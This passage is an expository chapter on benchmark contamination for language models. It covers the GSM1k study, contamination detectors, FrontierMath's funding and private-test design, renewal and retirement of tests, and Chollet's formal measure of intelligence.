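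A tester can estimate the effect of difficulty and brittleness by making the same kind of changes to newly written items, which the model can't have memorised. Suppose altering the public items lowers a model's accuracy from 85% to 75%, and altering the new items lowers it from 78% to 70%. Memorisation can't explain the 8-point drop on the new items, so it accounts for only about 2 of the 10 points lost on the public items. Giving people the original and altered items would also show whether the altered ones are harder.

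Two published methods use similar comparisons. ConStat, as described in *LastingBench* (2025), compares a model's performance on a benchmark with its performance on a reference benchmark, and counts any advantage that does not carry over as contamination. PaCoST compares a model's confidence on original items with its confidence on rewritten versions. *PaCoST* (2024) tested 400 items from each of six popular benchmarks, and each benchmark appeared contaminated for at least one model. However, models may also be less confident on the rewritten items because the wording is less natural.

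Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing how to alter the test items before scoring anything, then publishing the scores on both the original and altered items with their margins of error. Otherwise a tester could try many alterations and report only the one with the largest drop in score. A model whose score doesn't drop may still have trained on many variations of the same items.

### GSM1k, a newly written equivalent test

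The most direct check is to write a new test of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the score drops. This catches inflation both from memorised items and from choosing the luckiest of many attempts. Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, followed their example for GSM8K, OpenAI's 2021 set of school mathematics problems. Their new test, GSM1k, cost about $180,000 in wages.

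Equivalence was the hard part, and Zhang and colleagues worked on it from the start:

1. They showed human writers three GSM8K problems at a time and asked for new ones with the same number of steps, without help from a language model. They requested each number of steps about as often as it occurs in GSM8K.
2. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 survived this stage and 1,375 passed a further quality check.
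3. The researchers discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, since models find large numbers harder. This left 1,205.
4. They gave 19 people sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and paid them to find the odd one out. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
5. They had 14 people solve as many problems as possible in 15 minutes. The average was 4.07 for GSM8K and 4.36 for GSM1k.
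6. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models whose training data is older than GSM8K, and found little difference between the sets.

Some of these checks are weak on their own. Having fourteen people solve about four problems each can't reveal a small difference in difficulty, and neither can GPT-2's scores, which were below 1% on both sets. But several strong models did slightly better on GSM1k, so the new problems can't be much harder in general. The table shows percent accuracy for some of the 63 models.

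| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0 | 75.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 91.4 | 90.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 |
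| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |

The largest gap was 8 points. (The figure of 13% that Al-Lawati and colleagues cite for a private counterpart to GSM8K apparently comes from an earlier version of this study.) For 22 of the 63 models, the gap was so large that luck alone would produce it less than one time in twenty. Luck should produce about three such gaps among 63 models, so most of these gaps are probably real.

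The pattern within model families is more convincing than any single result. All six Phi models did worse on GSM1k, by 1.1 to 6.3 points, and so did every Mistral model except the largest, by 0.9 to 3.5 points. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families also tended to do worse, but less consistently. The strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed no clear gap.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the strong models show no gap: their developers may have filtered the training data better, or the models may be able to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. They favour the second, because Mistral is unlikely to have protected only its largest model from contamination. Memorisation can also add only a little to a score that is already high. If GPT-4o's true accuracy was 93% and it had memorised a fifth of GSM8K, the formula for memorised questions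 gives a rise of only 1.4 points, less than the margin of error of about 2 points. The lack of a gap therefore shows that GPT-4o's score was not inflated by much, but the model may well have seen the test.

The gaps also depend on the prompt. With a different set of worked examples in the instructions, the gap for Llama-3-8B-Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, and the gap for Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 3.1 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K with the first prompt, but 6.4 points lower with the second. Its GSM8K score rose from 18.7% to 76.0% with the second prompt, so the first comparison probably measured mostly how well the model followed the answer format.

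Memorised problems do not explain all of the gaps. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K text tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps, though it did not assign the text an especially high probability. Llemma's developers found a few GSM8K problems in its training data, yet its gap was minimal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on it.

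GPT-4o was among the newest models in the study, so we can infer little about current models from these results. Zhang and colleagues also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, and once published, it could no longer serve as a private test. Mathis (2025) provides somewhat newer evidence on mathematics in *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs*. He found modest gains from contamination at some levels of difficulty, but thinks contamination is unlikely to be the main reason for recent progress.

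Later comparisons of public and private tests often lack GSM1k's careful matching. When SWE-Bench Pro appeared, leading models scored about 23% on it, while similar models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, use this gap as evidence against the older scores, but they admit that the designers of SWE-Bench Pro chose longer and harder tasks. We can't estimate inflation from the gap without measuring how much harder those tasks are.

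### How many private items a comparison needs

Suppose a model scores 90% on 400 public items and 82% on 200 private ones of equal difficulty. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two accuracies and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of items. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{400} + \frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{200}} \approx 0.031$$

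A 95% margin of error is about twice this, or about 6 points. Since the gap is 8 points, the public score is probably inflated by between 2 and 14 points.

With 50 private items, the same gap is 8 points, give or take about 11. The true gap could easily be zero, so this result doesn't show that the score is inflated. More public items would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the private score. Even with an unlimited number of public items, the margin would still be more than 10 points. With 400 public items, the tester would need about 770 private ones to bring the margin down to 4 points.

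The margin of error accounts only for chance differences in which items are in each set. If the private items are 8 points harder, a model that has never seen any of the items will show the same gap, and a larger sample will only make the mistaken conclusion that its score is inflated look more certain.

### How detection fails

Detectors can fail even on models known to have trained on the test. Wang and colleagues tried ten detectors on the small reasoning models they had deliberately trained on half of each benchmark's questions. A detector gives each question a suspicion score, and the researchers measured how often a question from the training half got a higher score than one from the other half. The result would be 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for guessing.

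Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on worked solutions. Several simple detectors based on probabilities then reached about 73%, and one that also assumes knowledge of the kind of data used in training reached 89%. When they added a short stage of reinforcement learning, all the detectors became less accurate, and longer training weakened them further. The model's accuracy on the benchmarks stayed inflated, at 45.6% compared with 40.5% for a model that had gone through both stages on clean data.

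The detectors rely on a model being more confident about questions it has seen. Reinforcement learning makes the model more confident in general, which narrows the difference between seen and unseen questions. Wang and colleagues trace this to a rule in common reinforcement-learning methods that reweights and limits each update. A simpler method without the rule left signs that the model had seen the questions, and adding the rule to that method hid them.

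Almost all the detectors did about as well as guessing on models that were already good at reasoning before the researchers contaminated them. Those models had also become more confident about similar questions they hadn't seen. A newly written test might miss part of this inflation, because practice that raises scores on all questions of the same kind might not leave a gap between scores on old and new questions.

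Two reviews reach similar conclusions. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu et al., 2025) reviewed 50 papers and tested three common assumptions behind detectors. It found that methods based on these assumptions could do no better than guessing on pre-training data. *Are LLM Benchmarks Already Contaminated?* (Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) reviewed 55 studies and, according to Landgrebe and Smith, concluded that no existing method is consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training.

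Evidence is mixed on whether combining detectors helps. Mathis found that none of the detectors he tested, alone or combined, could reliably separate contaminated from clean mathematics items. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees*, report better results from a weighted combination that limits the share of false alarms among the flagged items. Such claims are hard to judge for commercial models because outsiders seldom know which items were in the training data. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) had to assume which texts its models had trained on.

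*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) separates two reasons a contamination check can fail, which researchers often report together. The comparison items may differ in content from the suspect ones, so that the detector reacts to the content instead of to memorization, or the sample may be too small to reveal the contamination. A tester who finds nothing should therefore say how much contamination there would have to be for the check to detect it. *EvalSafetyGap* likewise recommends reporting "no contamination detected" only together with the method used and the access it relied on.

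### What a published score should disclose

Outside checks are weak, so readers depend on what developers disclose. Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form with four fields: which groups of items the score covers, how much effort went into getting good answers from the model, what controls the tester used against contamination, and whether the tester repeated the test on regenerated items. "Unknown" is a valid entry. They had two outside coders examine 41 model reports and evaluation papers. Only 13% reported the effort behind a score, such as the number of attempts allowed, though this figure is approximate because the coders often disagreed.

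Combining the form with the checks for luck and selection gives this list:

- the exact version of the model, its harness, and the tools, time and number of attempts it had for each item
- how many variants or full test runs the developer scored, and how it chose the one it published
- the number of items, any that the tester left out, and the margin of error
- the training cutoff, and how the developer searched the training data for the items, their sources and reworded versions
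- scores on altered or newly written items, with margins of error and evidence that they are equally hard
- whether the model could find answers during the test, and whether anyone checked the logs
- "unknown" wherever the developer does not know.

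## How to keep test tasks unknown to developers

Nobody can reliably detect contamination afterwards, so test designers do better to prevent it. They have to decide who writes the tasks, which ones to publish, how to run the test and when to replace or retire it. Secrecy makes a test harder to cheat on, but also harder for outsiders to check.

### Who writes the tasks and who pays

Ideally, neither the people who write the tasks nor those who pay for them have a stake in any model's score. But good tasks are expensive, and AI developers have the money and a reason to pay. FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, needed research mathematicians to write them. A commenter on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* estimated from job advertisements that the set cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

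Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, describes its agreement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the statements and solutions for 250 of them and receives only the statements for the other 50. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it can't show the problems and answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

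Epoch also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before announcing its model o3 on 20 December, claiming a score of about 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper, but did not yet explain who owned the problems or had access to them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in online editors.

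Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the forum post, saying that the secrecy had been a mistake and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Commenters pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could check this, and that the company could benefit without training on the problems. Because it had the problems and answers, it could score as many versions of a model as it liked and keep the best, and no organiser could limit the number of attempts. None of this shows that OpenAI did so. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was accurate. But he said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on held-out problems, which Epoch was still developing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

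Besiroglu described the 50 held-out problems as unseen by OpenAI, but under the terms Epoch published, OpenAI receives the problem statements, though not the answers. It could study what kinds of problem are in the set, or pay mathematicians to solve them.

An organiser who accepts a developer's money should therefore insist on written terms. These should keep the hidden tasks from the developer and leave the organiser free to name its funders from the start and to show the tasks to independent reviewers. If developers do get access, they should all get it on the same terms. Epoch AI has adopted this last rule for a later collection of unsolved problems, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. It sells access to the programs that check solutions and promises to grant it "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity".

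### What to publish, and who can check the rest

Developers need some example tasks, because otherwise a model may fail only by giving its answers in the wrong format, as probably happened to one DeepSeek model in the GSM1k study. A few dozen published tasks are usually enough to make the format clear, while thousands would let developers train on a dense sample of the possible tasks.

The best argument against keeping tasks secret is that publishing them lets outsiders find mistakes. The first version of FrontierMath had 350 problems, of which 12 were public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In May 2026, Epoch announced in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it released a second version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after correcting 135 problems and removing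 12, together 42% of the original 350. By then the main set was more than fifteen months old.

If the official answers to a third of the problems are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly scores only about 67%. Comparisons between models are also less reliable, because on those problems a model loses credit for a right answer and may gain it for a wrong one.

Outsiders could have discovered the errors much sooner from a random sample. If 42% of the problems are faulty, the chance that 12 randomly chosen ones are all sound is $0.58^{12}$, or about 0.1%. But organisers are tempted to publish good examples, which are a poor guide to the quality of the rest. If outside mathematicians had checked 50 random problems, they could have estimated the share of faulty ones to within about 14 percentage points, but a seventh of the benchmark would no longer have been secret.

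Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the mistakes quickly. SWE-bench Verified was public, but eighteen months passed before OpenAI reported its faulty tests. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found documented quality problems in 40 of 60 benchmarks. Only four of the 60 were private, so at least 36 public ones had such problems. Checking a research-level problem can take an expert hours whether or not it is public. But publication lets people check without the organiser's permission and show others what they found.

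Organisers can get some of this advantage without publishing the whole test. They can give the test to independent experts who promise to keep the tasks secret but are allowed to publish the error rate. For FrontierMath, this would have required OpenAI's permission. Organisers can also publish each group of tasks when they replace it, so that outsiders can check old scores.

Known errors in a benchmark's official solutions can help detect cheating. A model that gives the same wrong answer as the official solution may have seen that solution, or it may have made the same natural mistake as the problem's author. To help distinguish these explanations, Epoch could check whether OpenAI's models reproduced the old wrong answers more often than equally strong models from companies without access.

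Unsolved problems don't need to be kept secret, because they have no known answer to leak. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Each has a formal statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the Open Problems collection, for which mathematicians propose questions that have resisted serious attempts and an editorial board reviews them. A program must be able to check every solution. One problem is to find a general way to construct certain graphs, and the program can test whether a proposed graph has the required properties.

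These tests have narrow uses, however. They can't distinguish between two models that solve none of the problems. Nobody knows in advance how hard each problem is, and a problem can't be reused once it has been solved. Few skills outside mathematics and programming produce answers that a computer can check so easily.

### Whether hidden tasks should resemble the published ones

If the organiser splits one pool of tasks at random into a public part and a hidden part, the two parts differ in difficulty only by chance. A higher score on the public part suggests that the system memorised tasks or that its developers chose the version that happened to do best on the public tasks. Training on many similar tasks raises both scores and so creates no gap between them.

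Hidden tasks expose dense practice only if they require something different from the published ones. If the published tasks are matrix puzzles in which shapes grow, rotate or add up, the hidden puzzles need rules that the published ones never use. Changing only the colours and shapes would hardly help, as the retest studies of people showed. With new rules, the score comes closer to measuring developer-aware generalization.

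Using new kinds of puzzle makes a lower score harder to interpret, because the new puzzles may simply be more difficult. The organiser therefore has to give both the old and new kinds to people who have practised neither. Inventing new kinds of task is also slow, and each kind serves this purpose only until developers learn about it.

An organiser who has the budget should make two hidden sets, one matched to the public tasks and one with new kinds of task, and report the scores separately. Suppose people who haven't practised score about 80% on the public set and on both hidden sets, while a model scores 85% on the public set, 84% on the matched set and 55% on the new kinds of task. The model has not memorised much of the public set, but its skill is much narrower than the people's.

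### Testing a model without giving its maker the tasks

The safest procedure is for the developer to give the organiser the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training. The organiser can then run the model on computers without an internet connection, so the tasks are never sent to the developer. This works for models whose weights are public, but most companies will not share the weights of a commercial model.

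Usually the organiser sends the tasks to the company's own computers instead, through the same interface that customers use. The company receives every question, but not the answers. It can promise not to keep the questions, and some companies offer a service that stores no records, but outsiders can't verify this. Tasks used this way are only *semi-private*. ARC Prize, which runs Chollet's tests, keeps a separate set of tasks for this purpose.

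Another option is to run the test in a secure environment, so that neither the model's owner nor the tasks' owner has to give its part to the other. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe TRUCE, a 2024 system that supports both this approach and testing by a trusted organiser. They warn that private testing limits how often developers can test their models, and that its cost especially burdens open-source projects.

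Whatever the procedure, the organiser should record which company received which tasks, and when. When testing a model that a company trained after receiving a task, a cautious tester will treat that task as known in advance. Records of a model's attempts need the same protection as the tasks, because they usually contain the questions. Epoch, for example, directs readers who want to examine FrontierMath attempts to those on the public problems.

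### How often to replace the tasks

A fixed private set of tasks doesn't need replacing until tasks leak, but every test run through a company's interface increases the risk of a leak. The table compares a fixed private set with three alternatives.

| Design | What it prevents | What it leaves possible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed private set | Training on the tasks, as long as none leak | Practice on similar tasks, and gradual leaks | Outsiders can't check the tasks |
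| Regularly renewed questions | Memorised answers, if the questions are newer than the model's training data | Practice on similar tasks | Continual work, and scores that are hard to compare over time |
| Tasks generated by a program | Memorised answers to particular tasks | Copying or inferring the program | Limited variety, and patterns that can give away answers |
| Data in a form meant to resist training | Accidental training on scraped text | Deliberate recovery of the questions | An untested method, and questions that outsiders can't read |

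LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records their dates, so a tester can limit scoring to those published after a model's training cutoff. LiveBench covers a wider range of subjects, and its organisers also renew its questions regularly. AntiLeakBench automatically builds new questions from facts that have recently changed.

Renewing the questions makes it easier to combine secrecy with outside checks, because organisers can publish the retired ones. The pace of renewal has to match how quickly developers train new models. For example, if an organiser replaces the oldest sixth of the questions every month and a model's training data ends three months before the test, half of the questions are older than the cutoff and the model may have trained on them. The organiser must then either report a separate score for the newer half or renew the whole test every three months.

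Al-Lawati and colleagues object that renewing the questions makes progress hard to track. A model that scores 74% in autumn may be no better than one that scored 70% in spring, if the autumn questions are easier. The organiser can estimate the difference in difficulty by testing a few unchanged models on both versions. If those models also score about four points higher on the autumn version, the rise from 70% to 74% is no sign of progress.

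### Tasks made by a generator, and the C-Test

A program can generate new tasks for every test with almost no extra work. Chollet objects that developers can work out how the program generates them and build that knowledge into their system, even though each task is new to the system.

José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, from the late 1990s, shows how this could happen. Its items are letter series: given *a, d, g, j*, the test-taker should answer *m*. Short programs for a simple imaginary computer generate the series, and mathematics determines how hard each one is. The measure of difficulty comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin. For a series $x$, it is

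$$Kt(x) = \min_p \left[\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p)\right]$$

where $p$ is any program that prints the series, $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits and $t(p)$ is the number of steps it takes. A series is easy if a short, fast program can produce it. Hernández-Orallo also excluded series with several equally simple explanations, so that each item had one defensible answer.

This met the demand that he and Dowe later made of tests for machines, since nobody has to give an item to people to find out how hard it is. But the definition also tells a developer how to write a program that solves the test:

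1. Build a copy of the imaginary computer.
2. Run all its possible programs side by side, giving shorter ones more time.
3. When one of them prints the letters in the question, let it print the next letter and give that as the answer.

The search takes roughly $2^{Kt}$ steps. At a difficulty of 20, that is about a million steps, which an ordinary computer completes in well under a second. As with ANALOGY, this is only system-centric generalization, because the developer supplied the space of possible rules and the preference for simple ones.

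Hiding the details of the imaginary computer would make this harder, but developers could still infer many of its instructions from published examples. They could also use those examples to write a similar generator and train a model on millions of its series. Chollet prefers tasks that people invent one by one, because developers then have no single program to reverse-engineer. Developers can also learn human writers' habits from enough examples, but it is harder to turn those habits into an unlimited supply of practice tasks.

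Generated tasks still help check whether a model has memorised particular answers, and they make it easy to build a very large test. Designers can also reserve some of the generator's rules for the hidden set. They should check that the tasks don't reveal their answers, as the answer options in the RAVEN puzzles did.

### Data meant to resist training

In May 2026 Al-Lawati and colleagues proposed publishing benchmarks in a form that models can answer but not learn from. Their proposal relies on the *cache* that a *Transformer*, the usual kind of language model, builds when it processes a question. At each layer, the model turns every word or part of a word into two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. It stores these in the cache and uses them while writing its answer, so it doesn't have to process the question again.

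The organiser would run each question through a widely used "anchor" model and publish the resulting cache instead of the text. The organiser would also publish the correct answer in plain text and the state of the question's last word at the second-to-last layer, which the model needs to begin its answer. A model could continue from the cache and this state. Ordinary training requires the words of the question, so a developer who scraped the files from the web would gain nothing from them.

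Models represent text differently, so testers would have to translate the cache for every other model. They could calculate the translation from the two models' weights, or describe each internal state by its similarity to the states that 100 to 500 shared examples produce. These similarities should be comparable across models. The files would also be large. A small Llama 2 model's cache for 100,000 words or parts of words takes up 50 gigabytes, though Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce this to about 350 megabytes.

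They base their case for the scheme on earlier research into its parts and report no trial of the whole. Translation could distort a ranking, because it may lose less of the question for a model that resembles the anchor. They acknowledge that the method works only for Transformers and is poorly suited to long conversations and agent tasks, because the input in those depends on what the model has already done.

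The scheme is also weak at keeping questions secret. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite attacks that recover text from a cache, but say that these work much less well on many newer models. An easier attack seems possible, because anyone with the anchor model could load the cache and instruct the model to repeat the question. A developer could also train a model to produce the published answer from the unchanged cache. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest keeping the anchor's weights secret in sensitive cases, but testers need those weights for the first method of translation. The scheme could therefore stop accidental contamination but probably not a determined cheat, and outsiders could no longer read the questions.

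### When to retire a test

Even a test that never leaks stops being useful once it can't tell the best models apart. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark *saturated* when the scores of the top models are too close together to distinguish and are near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. They chose 60 text benchmarks, mostly from the reports of major developers, and 23 researchers recorded the properties of each, including its age and size. The measure of saturation uses the best score $s_1$, the fifth-best score $s_5$ and the number of items $n$:

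$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}$$

$R$ measures the gap between the two scores relative to the difference one might expect from chance. $S$ is close to 1 if the gap is small by comparison, and close to 0 if it is large.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated ($S$ of 0.7 or more). The share was 42.9% for benchmarks under two years old and 54.5% for those over five, though the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. They found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and conclude that organisers should not rely on secrecy alone to keep a test useful in the long term.

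That advice is sensible, but the comparison behind it is very weak because only four of the benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true saturation rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. FrontierMath is on the list and presumably counts as private, although one of the companies whose models it tests had most of the answers.

Saturation is also a poor measure of whether secrecy makes scores more accurate. Models that really improve at a task will end up with similar high scores whether or not the tasks are secret, so a private test can saturate as fast as a public one and still give more accurate scores. Contamination can even make a benchmark look less saturated, if it raises the score of one leading model and not the others. Comparisons such as the one between GSM8K and GSM1k are better evidence of secrecy's effect.

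The measure also exaggerates the role of chance. The usual standard error divides by $n$, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{n}$ so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the results. This treats a test of 1,000 items as if it had about 32. The table shows their published values for three benchmarks and the values the same formula gives with the usual standard error.

| Benchmark | Published $S$ | $S$ with the usual standard error |
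|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.77 | less than 0.001 |

With the usual standard error, LiveCodeBench still separates the first model from the fifth very clearly. Akhtar and colleagues also tried that standard error and found that the order of the 60 benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same of five saturation categories. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many have stopped being useful. LiveBench's best models scored only about 79%, but it counts as saturated with either standard error, so renewing the questions evidently didn't keep those models' scores apart.

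Organisers should decide in advance when they will retire a test. Reasonable grounds include:

- the best models' scores differ by less than the usual margin of error, and adding more or harder tasks is impractical
- the best score has reached the share of tasks that are free of faults
- models do clearly better on the old hidden tasks than on newly written ones of equal difficulty
- the tasks have leaked, or have gone to most of the companies whose models the test compares.

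Once a test is retired, the organiser can publish the tasks, the answers and each model's result on every task, so that others can correct the scores for any faults they find. The organiser should secure the right to publish in its first contract with whoever funds the test. Epoch, for example, can't publish OpenAI's FrontierMath problems without OpenAI's permission.

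## How to account for built-in knowledge, training and difficulty

Suppose two systems each solve 80% of the puzzles in a test that nobody outside the organiser's team has seen. One has trained on ten million puzzles of the same kind and the other on fifty. Keeping the test secret has prevented both from memorising the answers, but the scores alone don't show which system would learn to solve a new kind of puzzle faster.

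*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which presents tests for AI systems modelled on animal experiments, describes how psychologists interpret an animal's result in light of its evolutionary history, earlier training and familiarity with the set-up. A rat that runs a maze without a mistake has shown little if it has run the same maze every day for a month. Chollet tried to build such corrections into a formula for measuring intelligence, which roughly divides how far a system had to go beyond its training by how much built-in knowledge and training it had.

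### Algorithmic complexity

The formula needs a unit of knowledge, which Chollet takes from algorithmic information theory. The theory measures the information in a string of bits, $s$, by the length of the shortest program that prints it. This length is the string's *algorithmic complexity*, $H(s)$. A string of a million zeros has a low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

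The *relative* complexity $H(s_1 \mid s_2)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $s_1$ when given $s_2$ as input. It is close to zero if $s_2$ already contains $s_1$, and close to $H(s_1)$ if the two are unrelated. Since programs are strings of bits, relative complexity also measures how much information it takes to turn one program into another.

In Chollet's setup, a system trains on a sequence of situations, called a *curriculum*, and then produces a finished program for the task. The tester scores this program on new situations. In simplified notation, let $S$ be the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the test, $R$ the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, and $I_0$ the system before training.

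### Priors, experience and generalization difficulty

A system's priors are the fraction of the solution that it already has at the start:

$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid I_0)}{H(S)}$$

Only relevant knowledge counts. Adding an encyclopedia of birds to a chess program would hardly change its priors for chess.

Experience adds up what the system could learn at each step of training. If $I_t$ is the system at step $t$ and $d_t$ is the data it receives there, then

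$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)} \sum_t \left[ H(S \mid I_t) - H(S \mid I_t, d_t) \right]$$

Each term measures how much closer that step's data could bring a perfect learner to the solution. Data the system has already absorbed adds nothing. If a slow learner has to see the same data again, the part it missed the first time counts again.

*Generalization difficulty* is how far the behaviour needed in the test differs from what was sufficient in training. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. A program trains on two of them: −0.75 has the label *false* and 0.15 has the label *true*. The shortest program that gets both right might answer *true* for any number above zero. If the test point is −0.1 and its label is *true*, this program fails. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. The formula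 measures how much of the solution is still missing, given the shortest training program and the initial system:

$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid R, I_0)}{H(S)}$$

Including $I_0$ makes this the developer-aware version, because whatever the developers built into the system reduces the difficulty. Without $I_0$, the formula would measure system-centric difficulty.

Chollet describes $GD$ as the fraction of the solution's complexity that the training program and the initial system "explain", but his formula gives the fraction they leave unexplained. He must mean the formula, because he also writes that the difficulty is zero when the shortest training program already does well enough in the test.

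For one task and one curriculum, the system's score is $GD/(P+E)$. The full measure averages this over tasks:

$$\text{Intelligence} = \underset{T}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the skill required on task $T$, $\omega_T$ is the value the tester places on reaching that skill, and $p_C$ is the probability of curriculum $C$. The sum includes only curricula after which the system reaches the required skill, so a system that succeeds half the time gets about half the credit.

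### A worked example

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, there is only one possible curriculum, and all tasks have equal value, so the weights can be ignored. Two systems reach the required skill. One starts with little knowledge of the task and learns it, while the other has most of the solution written into it.

| | Learner | Hard-coded system |
|---|---|---|
| Bits missing at the start | 900 | 50 |
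| Bits gained in training | 400 | 20 |
| Bits still missing, given the training program and the initial system | 500 | 30 |
| Priors $P$ | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Experience $E$ | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Generalization difficulty $GD$ | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Score $GD/(P+E)$ | 1.00 | 0.03 |

An ordinary test would rate the two as equal, but here the learner scores about thirty times higher. The learner can find the 1,000-bit program or a longer one that does well enough.

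A third system might start with the same knowledge as the learner but absorb only half of the new information in the data on each pass. The first pass contains 400 bits, the second contains the 200 the system missed, the third contains 100, and so on, for a total of nearly 800. The system's score is about 0.5/(0.1 + 0.8), or 0.56.

The example also shows why the difficulty must be developer-aware. If the training program alone leaves 600 bits missing, the system-centric difficulty is 0.6 for every system. The hard-coded system would then score 0.6/0.97, or 0.62, and get credit for generalizing even though its programmers had supplied nearly all of the answer.

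### Objections to the measure

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that no program can compute $H$ in general, or even estimate it to within a fixed margin. Finding a program that prints a string sets an upper limit on the string's complexity, but a much shorter program may exist.

The numbers also depend on the choice of programming language. Changing the language changes $H$ by at most a constant, which theorists usually ignore, but Gurevich shows that this constant can greatly change a ratio. Suppose $GD$ is 1/100 in one language, and every program is a million bits longer in another. The same task then has a $GD$ of 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. Gurevich accepts in principle that testers would agree on a single sensible language, but much smaller differences also matter. If every program in the worked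 example were 200 bits longer, the learner would score 1.4 and the hard-coded system 0.24. The learner would still score higher, but by a factor of about six instead of about thirty.

Gurevich concludes that Chollet's approach does not really depend on this mathematics, which can serve as inspiration. That seems right, because the formula is useful as a list of what a tester has to control and the direction in which each item should change the verdict, but testers can't use it to calculate a score for publication.

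The result also depends on the choice of tasks. Suppose system A scores 1.0 on picture puzzles and 0.2 on word puzzles, while system B scores 0.4 and 0.6. If both kinds of puzzle have equal value, A averages 0.6 and B averages 0.5. If word puzzles have three times the value, A averages 0.4 and B averages 0.55. Chollet accepts this because he thinks intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks. For general AI, he proposes the range of human tasks. But he defines a system's *scope* as the valuable tasks it can learn. If a tester averaged each system over its own scope, a system that could learn only one task might beat a versatile one. A fair comparison needs the same list of tasks for both systems, with a zero for any task a system never learns.

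Nobody can estimate $P$ for a language model, even roughly. A developer with all the training data can't tell how much of it is relevant to a particular task. It is also unclear whether pre-training counts as experience or as part of the initial system. A tester who only wants to compare models can partly avoid these problems by choosing tasks on which the models' knowledge is unlikely to help, or by giving all the models the same further training.

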